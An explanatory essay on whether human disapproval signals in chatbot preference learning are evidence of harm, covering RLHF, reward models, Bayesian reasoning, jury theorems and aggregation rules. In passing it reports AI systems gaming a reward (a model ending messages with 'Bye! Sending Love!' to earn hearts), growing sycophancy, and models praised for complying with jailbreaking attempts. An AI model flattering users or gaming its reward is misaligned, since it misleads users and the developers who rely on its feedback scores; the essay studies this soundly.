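# When human disapproval is reliable evidence of harm in AI preference learning

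## Disapproval, harm and how AI systems learn from human judgments

Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgments of which outputs are better or worse. Chatbot developers rely on it because nobody can write a complete rule for a good answer, but most people can recognise one. Paid raters supply some of these judgments by comparing answers side by side. Users supply others when they click thumbs-down, leave a low rating, flag a reply or complain about it in public. Any recorded negative reaction of this kind is a disapproval signal. Developers use these signals to adjust a model, choose between versions of it and find its faults, and in each case they assume something about what the signals are evidence of.

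Suppose a chatbot gives nearly the same reply to everyone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the reply gets 1,000 thumbs-down clicks in a week. The reply may have called the combination safe, which is dangerous because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. Or it may have correctly advised against the combination and referred people to a pharmacist, in which case the clicks may come from people who wanted a quick yes. The click count alone can't distinguish these cases. The developer could retrain the model to avoid such replies, hold back the next version, ask a pharmacist to read the reply, or do nothing.

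### Volume, intensity, breadth and harm

The volume of disapproval is the number of disapproval signals, regardless of who sent them. It is hard to interpret without the size of the audience. A thousand clicks is a rate of 20% among 5,000 readers but 0.05% among two million. Intensity is how strong each signal is, on a stated scale. A thumbs-down button has no scale, so it records the same signal from a reader who found the reply long-winded and a reader whose father ended up in hospital. Breadth is how many different people, and different kinds of people, disapprove. A thousand clicks might come from a thousand users in many countries, from 25 users who each regenerated the reply and voted it down 40 times, or from members of one forum who followed the same link.

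Harm is a setback to someone's health, safety, property, rights or other interests, whether or not anyone objects to it. The volume, intensity and breadth of disapproval describe people's reactions, not the harm itself. A patient who bleeds after taking both drugs has been harmed even if he never connects the bleeding with the chatbot. Disapproval and harm can therefore occur together or separately.

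Some outputs are both harmful and condemned. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good chatbot answers to see whether feedback would help a model repair them. In one example, they took a database command that deletes the accounts of inactive users and removed the condition that limits it to those users. Anyone who ran the altered command would delete every account and soon have reason to complain. Disapproval is likely to follow harm closely in a case like this, because the damage is immediate and easy to trace to the answer.

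People also approve of some harmful outputs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, compares the percentage of thumbs ratings that were thumbs-up in different kinds of conversation. This percentage was above the baseline in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's picture of reality. It was also above the baseline where that distortion appeared to have actually happened, but well below it where a conversation had distorted the user's value judgments or actions. This may be because people notice an action they regret more readily than a false belief.

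The person who approves may also not be the person at risk. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of chat logs and found users praising models for complying with improper requests. In one collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaking attempts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training.

Users can also disapprove of a harmless reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan. They had a language model judge whether negative feedback from real conversations would apply to every user who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A human annotator checked 165 of these judgments and marked 86.1% as correct. So roughly half of the objections concerned one person's wishes or circumstances. This figure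 does not measure how many replies were harmless, because a personal objection can still indicate harm, such as when someone with an allergy complains about an ingredient.

The fourth combination, harmless and liked, presumably covers much everyday use, such as when a user gets help with a birthday letter and sends back a heart. A developer who sees only clicks knows which replies users liked or disliked, but not which replies in either group were harmful.

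### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method for turning judgments into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the usual procedure to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and has it write two or more answers to the same prompt. Raters pick the better answer. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an output and gives the prediction as a single number. The language model then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where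 it started.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose A. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave it. A choice of A adds 0.31 to the total penalty and a choice of B adds 1.31, so choices that the model rated less probable have a larger effect on the scores.

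Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that comparisons can determine differences in reward but not its level. The scores therefore have no natural zero below which an answer counts as harmful. Lambert points out that training can proceed even if every answer in a comparison is correct, or every one is wrong. If two replies both wrongly call ibuprofen safe with warfarin, raters may prefer the clearer one, and it will get the higher score.

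RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. The same formula applies when a language model does the judging, but its judgments reflect people's actual disapproval less directly.

### What a yes/no comparison discards

A comparison records which answer won but not by how much. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two pairs of answers, one in which the worse answer contains an obvious spelling error and one in which it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly all raters choose the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry formula assigns nearly the same score gap to each. The problem grows when a developer has to choose between whole models. In another example, model B wins on two prompts out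 of three through small improvements worth 0.2 each, while model A wins on the third by removing a medical error, an improvement worth 100, yet counting wins favours B. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such wins and losses can always find the best available model.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters made more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone, so the amounts contained information about the intensity of preferences that the choices lacked. The payments were hypothetical, however, and a strong preference for one answer does not show that the other is harmful. One of their examples,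 with a high price of 6.34 on their scale, is a question about data structures to which the worse answer was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. That answer was useless, but it does not appear to have hurt anyone.

Developers often discard the strength of raters' preferences even when they have collected it. Lambert describes an early project in which raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the developers trained the reward model using only which response each rater preferred. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

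The second loss is information about who disapproves. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Both produce a 50% win rate and so a score gap of zero. For the warfarin question, a zero gap might mean that nobody minds which reply appears, or that half the users badly need the reply that the other half cannot stand. Under fairly mild assumptions, a second comparison from each rater is enough to tell such populations apart. Many developers instead keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so an answer preferred by 40% of raters and one preferred by 5% are both recorded as losers. Fitting the scores is itself a way of combining votes, close to the Borda count.

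### Where disapproval enters

Pairwise comparisons, the most familiar kind of preference data, record disapproval only as one answer losing to another. Binary labels apply to a single output. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, for example, trains models on outputs marked desirable or undesirable, without pairs. Companies can also collect such labels from users at scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes separate classifiers that each predict whether a reply will trigger a particular user signal, and calls the effective use of these signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

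A binary label can record disapproval that nobody expressed. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model for Meta's chatbot on "Love Reactions", hearts that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. A reply with a heart counted as 1 and a reply without one as 0. Users seldom send hearts after a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals that nobody had objected to. Users may object to refusals less often than these scores suggest. In the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as frequent before negative feedback as elsewhere.

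Harm ratings by paid raters come closer to measuring harm, because the raters judge whether an output is unsafe rather than whether they enjoyed it. For example, Han and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on expert annotations of safety violations, partly to offset the bias against refusals. Such ratings are still opinions about harm, and Rawat warns that people who label data may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

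The last entry point is the decision to launch. Across ten past versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the Love reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that followed in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore propose using the score, together with checks on safety and accuracy, to block versions that users would like less. They also found that users whose share of thumbs-down clicks was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. So thumbs-down clicks help predict who will leave, but leaving is a commercial outcome and may have nothing to do with harm.

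### Training target, evaluation and alarm

The same 1,000 clicks can be used as a training target, an evaluation or an alarm, and how serious it is to misread them depends on the use. A training target is a score that training pushes the model to satisfy. An evaluation uses the score to measure or compare finished models, while an alarm only prompts someone to investigate.

Training magnifies errors in the reward it optimises. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and the reward model wrongly scores the more agreeable one 0.5 higher. With β = 1, the agreeable answer becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other. With β = 10, it becomes 148 times as likely. The model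 may also learn to produce outputs that raise the score without pleasing people much. When Han and colleagues trained their model too strongly to earn hearts, it began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them rather than what is true or good for them, can grow in the same way, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case.

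Evaluation does not change the model, so a misleading score does damage only through the decisions people base on it. However, the boundary between evaluation and training is not sharp. A developer who builds dozens of versions and always releases the one with the fewest thumbs-down clicks is selecting for whatever avoids those clicks, much as training would, but more slowly.

Disapproval needs the least reliability when it serves only as an alarm. If a pharmacist can check the warfarin reply in a few minutes, the clicks are worth following up even if they prove nothing, because a false alarm wastes only those minutes. Written complaints can also help models correct their errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models simulated user feedback on the planted errors, a small model's rate of successful repair rose from 42.7% to 77.9%, and a larger model's from 86.3% to 95.6%. They also saw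 gains on real conversations, but the automatic ratings of success there agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

An alarm of this kind cannot detect harm that users like or fail to notice. A reply that wrongly called the two drugs safe might get very few thumbs-down clicks, since most readers would be reassured and those who later bled might never connect the bleeding to the chatbot. Finding such replies requires checks that do not depend on users objecting, such as having pharmacists read a random sample of the chatbot's answers about medicines.

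## Probability theory: when many objections add up to evidence

An objection is evidence of harm only if people object to harmful outputs more often than to harmless ones. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more often:

likelihood ratio = P(objection if harm occurred) / P(objection if no harm occurred).

Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update the odds of harm, which are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. The odds after an objection equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

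### One objection, three objections and copies

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a reader objects to a harmful reply 10% of the time and to a harmless one 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 10. Before anyone objects, the odds of harm are 1 to 49. One objection multiplies the odds by 10, making them 10 to 49, a chance of about 17%. Counting gives the same answer. If 10,000 replies have one reader each, the 200 harmful replies draw 20 objections and the 9,800 harmless ones draw 98, so 20 of the 118 objections concern harmful replies. Most objections are false alarms, despite the ratio of 10, because harmless replies are 49 times as common.

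If three people read the reply and object independently, each objection multiplies the odds of harm by ten. The odds reach 1,000 to 49, which is about a 95% chance of harm. Objections are independent if, among harmful replies and also among harmless ones, one reader's objection doesn't make another's more likely. If the second and third readers copied the first, they would have objected whatever the reply contained, so their objections have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance of harm stays at 17%.

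Even a little copying removes most of the value of a second objection. Suppose the second reader sees the first objection, copies it 10% of the time, and otherwise judges the reply independently. Among replies the first reader objected to, the second reader will object to 19% of the harmful ones and about 11% of the harmless ones. The second objection is therefore only 1.7 times as likely when the reply is harmful, and the two objections together raise the chance of harm to 26%, compared with 67% if they were independent. Independent objections to harmless replies are rare, so even a low rate of copying produces more objections to them than independent judgment does. This is a serious problem for counts of angry posts on social media, where people often repeat each other's anger.

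Readers who don't object also provide evidence. In the example, they stay silent about 90% of harmful replies and 99% of harmless ones, so each silence multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.91, and 24 silences roughly cancel one objection. The combined evidence therefore points to harm only when more than about 4% of readers object. The 1,000 clicks on the warfarin reply would be strong evidence of harm if 5,000 independent readers had seen it, and strong evidence against harm if two million had. Most real users never touch the thumbs-down button, so the true threshold is probably far lower. To estimate it, a developer needs an outcome check, which compares disapproval signals with an independent measure of harm, such as pharmacists' verdicts on a random sample of replies.

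### When harmful replies please people

If harmful replies please their readers, as sycophantic ones can, an objection may be evidence against harm. Suppose readers object to 0.5% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is then one half, so an objection lowers the odds of harm from 1:49 to 1:98, a chance of about 1%. Three independent objections lower the chance to about 0.25%, but a developer who still believed the ratio was 10 would wrongly put it at 95%. Every further objection would make the developer more confident that the reply was harmful.

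Both ratios could hold for the same chatbot. Users who lose their accounts to a faulty database command will complain, while users who receive false reassurance may send a heart. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the kinds of output and harm involved, and a developer who measures it for one kind cannot assume it holds for another.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, he assumed that each judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being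 right rises with the size of the group (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

By the same arithmetic, adding judges makes the majority less accurate if each judge does worse than chance. When each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and in a group of 101 only 2%.

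In the first example, the readers act as a jury if an objection counts as a vote for "harmful" and silence as a vote for "harmless". Each reader is right about 97% of replies, far better than chance. But a large jury deciding by majority would never catch a harmful reply, because only a tenth of its readers object to one. It would be right about the 98% of replies that are harmless and wrong about the rest. Condorcet's second assumption fails here because everyone judges the same reply and nearly everyone misses the same harm. A developer can still use the readers' reactions, but has to compare the objection rate with the break-even rate of 4% instead of waiting for a majority.

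People who never communicate can also make the same error. Voters in a secret ballot still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to think that secrecy makes their votes independent. Readers of the warfarin reply may all have seen the same outdated leaflet, or may all dislike its curt opening sentence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem that allows for such common causes. It assumes that judges are independent only once their shared circumstances are fixed. Those circumstances may be misleading, as long as helpful ones are at least as common as ones that mislead to the same degree. Suppose that in 80% of cases the shared evidence gives each judge a 60% chance of being right, and in the other 20% a 40% chance. One judge is right 56% of the time and a majority of 11 about 65% of the time, but even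 a million judges can't do better than 80%. Large groups in this theorem are more accurate than small ones, but they are still limited by the evidence their members share. More clicks therefore won't expose a drug interaction if none of the readers has any sign of it.

### The effective number of judgments

A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much of a crowd's size survives when its errors are correlated. If n people make judgments whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, their effective number is

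n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of one judgment by n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, the same as if there were fewer independent judgments. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion for estimates with correlated errors. As n grows, the effective number of independent judgments approaches 1/r.

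| People judging | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.05 between any two readers would be hard to notice, yet it makes 1,000 readers only about as informative as 20 independent ones. In the first example, 1,000 independent readers would be enough to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones easily, because the objection rate for a harmful reply would typically fall within a percentage point of 10%. With r = 0.05, the typical deviation is nearly seven points, so an observed rate of 4% could easily come from either kind of reply. Adding another 100,000 readers would barely help, whereas halving the correlation would nearly double the effective number of independent readers.

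Researchers have measured these correlations most directly for language models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, whereas with independent errors it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of those, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

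People did better in the same study. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the data set. The formula then gives correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of about 6 to 12 effective judgments, however many people take part. These figures are rough because Kohli counted anyone who disagreed with the majority as mistaken, although some sentences were ambiguous, and treated the human raters as interchangeable. Judgments of chatbot replies could also be more or less correlated than judgments of sentence pairs.

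Correlated judges may still be worth combining. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses language models to label products for online shops, estimated that its panel of 21 judges was worth about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from the same family. If human readers behave similarly, an objection from a new kind of person will add more than another from the same forum.

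### Diversity and social influence

The effective number describes random error and does not correct a shared bias. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that visitors to a country fair had collectively guessed the weight of an ox very accurately. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* gives the usual explanation: individual errors cancel if the guesses are independent and spread symmetrically around the truth. Diversity helps make guesses independent but does not guarantee that they are spread symmetrically. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) points out that no amount of diversity helps if everyone is ignorant of the issue or if opinions are varied but heavily skewed. For example, if a thousand people from fifty countries all assume that over-the-counter painkillers are safe, they will all be wrong about taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

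When people can see each other's answers, a crowd may become more unanimous without becoming more accurate. Knowledge Problem's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* describes an experiment in which 144 people answered factual questions and could revise their estimates after learning what others had said. The estimates grew less diverse, and the crowd lost much of its initial advantage. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, if a group starts out biased, influence can draw its estimates closer together around the wrong value. An observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would then be more confident despite being no better informed.

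Other researchers have found that influence can help. In the simulations in *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, crowds chose between options instead of estimating numbers, and influence made them wiser. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of influence depends jointly on how centralised the network is and how people's first estimates are distributed, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

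It also matters whether people vote in sequence. Frey and van de Rijt (2020), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, argue that seeing others' votes helps when everyone has first voted independently, but hurts when people vote one after another. In their experiments with real participants, sequential voting made individuals more accurate on average but majorities wrong more often. Following earlier votes helped each person, but the group lost the information that their independent votes would have added. The European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* describes an online version in which 100 people answered the same question in turn. Later participants eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones an early wrong majority persisted through all 100 answers.

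Private thumbs-down clicks resemble independent first votes, at least when users haven't already read about the reply elsewhere. Comments under a viral screenshot are closer to votes cast in turn, where each voter sees the earlier votes. A later objection still adds evidence if the objector has checked the claim, for example by reading a pharmacist's complaint and then looking up the two drugs. Other complaints are much weaker evidence. The US consumer finance regulator received more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, while credit-repair businesses and others were misusing its complaint process (CFPB, 2026). A few persistent complainers can also raise the volume without adding independent judgments.

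### Who objects and who stays silent

All these calculations assume that a developer knows how readily harmed people object. Those who object are not a random sample of those affected. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to complaint into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. The injured person has to recognise the injury, hold someone responsible for it and then ask that party for a remedy. In the paper's example of asbestosis, a lung disease, shipyard workers had long taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. They could blame an employer or a manufacturer only once they began to see this as a problem. A patient who bleeds after following a chatbot's advice can drop out at any of the three steps, and in each case the developer receives no complaint.

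Even people who know that something went wrong often do nothing, and not always because the problem was small. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) asked people in the UK about problems with things they had bought. People took no action in 22% of incidents, even though the survey counted asking a relative for help as action. They contacted the seller in about 59% of all incidents and left an online review in about 11%. The most common reason for inaction was that the problem wasn't serious enough (27%), followed by the belief that acting would not succeed (21%). The median value of the product was £30 when people gave the first reason and £189 when they gave the second, so some people took no action even when the product was expensive.

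Consumers who were struggling financially were more likely to report serious harm from a problem, but also more likely to leave one unaddressed. Among consumers who had experienced a problem, 33% of those finding it very difficult to manage financially reported a very negative effect on their household finances, compared with 5% of those living comfortably. In the first group, 40% had left at least one problem unaddressed, compared with 33% of people who were comfortable or doing all right. This gap may be partly because people in financial difficulty had more problems, and so more chances to leave one unaddressed. The survey also missed any harm that people had not noticed.

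Researchers can use medical records to look for people who were injured but never complained. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, matched the records of more than 30,000 patients in New York hospitals in 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients whom negligent care had injured, and only 8 of them had filed a claim. After weighting, the rate was 1.53%, about twelve times the rate among all patients, so a claim was fairly strong evidence of negligence. But negligent injuries were so rare that, at this rate, the estimated 27,179 in the state would account for only about 416 of its 3,570 claims, or 12%. The margin of error is wide, and some of the other claimants may have been injured without negligence. Still, the result resembles the first chatbot example, in which an objection greatly raised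 the chance of harm but most objections were false alarms.

Repeated complaints about the same problem can show how readily people complain. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as damaged street trees. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few damaged trees or residents who seldom report them. The researchers took the first report as evidence that a problem existed, then measured how quickly further reports of it arrived. If a fallen tree draws another report every five days on average, people probably also took about five days to report it the first time. Residents reported more hazardous problems faster, which supports using complaints as an alarm. But similar problems drew reports three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, so equal numbers of reports could reflect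 very different amounts of damage.

A chatbot developer could try the same method on replies that many people receive in nearly the same form. The method would fail if later objectors were copying earlier ones, because it assumes that further reports arrive independently at a steady rate. It also cannot detect a kind of harm that nobody reports.

Some people have no way to send a signal. A man whose daughter asks the chatbot about his medicines has no thumbs-down button, and neither does someone whom the chatbot defames to a stranger. An average objection rate can hide such cases. Suppose the 10% rate for harmful replies in the first example is an average over two equally common kinds. Readers object to 19% of the replies whose harm they can see, but to only 1% of those whose harm goes unnoticed or falls on someone else, the same rate as for harmless replies. If 1% of thousands of independent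 readers object to a reply, the developer can rule out visible harm, but the chance of hidden harm stays at about 1% however many more readers respond.

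## How aggregation rules turn the same disapproval into different decisions

Now suppose that everyone gives feedback. A hundred people who asked a chatbot what to take for a sore knee read three possible replies and score their disapproval of each from 0 to 10. Reply A recommends ibuprofen in two curt lines. Reply B recommends it in a longer, friendlier message. Reply C asks which other medicines the person takes before it recommends anything.

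| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 35 people | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 people | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 230 | 190 | 180 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 55 like A's brevity, the 35 find it rude, and the 10 object strongly to both recommendations. The 10 may take warfarin and know that combining it with ibuprofen is dangerous, or they may belong to a forum with a grudge against ibuprofen's makers. Their scores would be the same either way, so the table doesn't show whether A and B are harmful. The developer still has to release one reply, and the choice depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's judgments into one score, ranking or decision.

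### Three replies, three winners

Pairwise majority compares the replies two at a time. A beats B by 65 to 35 and beats C by 55 to 45, so A wins. The ten people who detest A count among the 65 who prefer it to B, because they gave A a 9 and B a 10.

Choosing the option with the lowest median score also selects A. More than half of the people gave A a score of 0, so its median is 0, and the other 45 could all raise their scores for A to 10 without changing the result.

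With three replies, Borda count gives each person's favourite two points, their second choice one and their last choice none. B wins with 125 points, against 120 for A and 55 for C. Most people prefer A to B, but 35 people rank A last and only ten rank B last.

Choosing the option with the lowest total selects C, because the ten people add 90 points of disapproval to A and 100 to B, which outweighs the mild annoyance that C causes everyone else. If the ten had felt less strongly and given A, B and C scores of 1, 2 and 0, no one's ranking would change, but B would have the lowest total, at 110.

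C also wins if the developer compares each reply's average score in the group that dislikes it most and picks the reply with the lowest. Those averages are 9 for A, 10 for B and 2 for C.

Counting complainers can make A, B or C win, depending on the threshold for a complaint. If a score of 3 or more counts, A has 45 complainers, B has ten and C has none, so C wins. If a score of 2 is enough, C has 90 complainers and B wins. If a score of 1 is enough, B has 100 and A wins with 45. A thumbs-down button works in much the same way, except that each user sets their own threshold for clicking it.

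If the ten take warfarin, C is the only safe choice. The lowest-total rule and the worst-group rule both select C, but only because the ten reported strong disapproval. Both rules would also select C for the forum members. If the ten had not known about the interaction and had scored the replies as the 55 did, both rules would have selected B.

### Reward models and Borda count

A developer who trains a reward model on pooled comparisons already uses one of these rules. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

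At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each reply equals the reply's average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank replies by average win rate, which is the same order as their Borda points. In the sore-knee example, the fitted scores are about 1.00 for B, 0.93 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that B beats A 52% of the time, although only 35 of the 100 people prefer B to A. The model mispredicts individual contests like this one because no set of three scores can reproduce all three observed win rates.

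A small change in data preparation would reverse the decision. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the developer first keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, the reward model follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the developer would release A.

Neither version gives extra weight to a minority with a strong objection. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and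 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it produces an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but four in five comparisons go against mentioning it.

Borda count does not always make this error. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that reward models rank replies by their average benefit if people's opinions vary around the average in the same random pattern for every reply. This condition fails when a reply is dangerous for a few people and harmless for the rest, because opinions of that reply vary far more than opinions of other replies.

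Pooling can also weaken the influence of raters' explicit judgments about harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic data set in which raters judged some replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on the harmlessness judgments, the helpfulness judgments, and both together, then tested them on pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

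Their remedy was to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply and judge the reply by the low end. This reduced the failures to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on the same data. However, a wide range shows only that raters disagreed or judged by different standards, not which of them were right about harm.

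Borda count also depends on which replies are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of A, and people are evenly split between A and the paraphrase. A and its paraphrase now get 170 points each, B gets 160 and C gets 100. B no longer wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for chatbots, because a language model can easily produce many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to define how similar two replies must be to count as close.

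### When training overrules a majority, or everyone

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, tests rules against axioms, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward model produces that ranking. In the sore-knee example that ranking is A, B, C, so Borda count violates this axiom by putting B first.

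Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality when the reward model can give each reply any score. Real reward models can't, because they compute scores from features that replies share so that they can score replies nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that training it with the Bradley-Terry formula, or with any of a broad family of similar methods, can violate both axioms.

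Their counterexample has two features, which we can call length and warmth. One group of raters values both equally, and another wants shorter replies and doesn't care about warmth. Most of the recorded comparisons are between replies of very different lengths, on which the groups disagree, so the best fit may give positive weight to length and none to warmth. If two replies are nearly identical but one is 0.1 units shorter and 0.2 units warmer, both groups prefer that one, the first because the gain in warmth exceeds the loss in length and the second because it is shorter. A reward model with those weights nevertheless gives it the lower score, because it counts only the loss in length.

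*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains this failure by comparing the model's weights to a limited budget. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences have the most influence on how training sets the weights. The trained model can therefore violate a unanimous preference if it concerns a small difference that few comparisons capture. The paper treats written principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as the voters, so a reply that is less helpful and more toxic than another may still earn a higher reward.

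They also found that more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still violate Pareto optimality. For models with simple weights, they restored Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all differences are the same size, though majority consistency can still fail there. This suggests that developers could reduce Pareto failures by choosing comparisons more carefully.

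Other researchers have changed the rule instead of the data. Ge and colleagues designed a version of the Copeland rule that satisfies both axioms for models with simple weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates the axioms less often than Bradley-Terry training. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du constructed training formulas that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Both rules would put A first in the sore-knee example. The formulas work with ordinary training methods, but An and colleagues tested them only on synthetic data. In a companion review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), An and Du warn that if training only encourages a property, the property may fail without anyone noticing.

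No scoring rule can represent every set of majority preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer one reply to a second, two thirds prefer the second to a third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, so any set of scores must contradict at least one majority. A crude reward model may hide the cycle by treating two of the replies as identical, while a more detailed model exposes it. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and three real data sets, a model with an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

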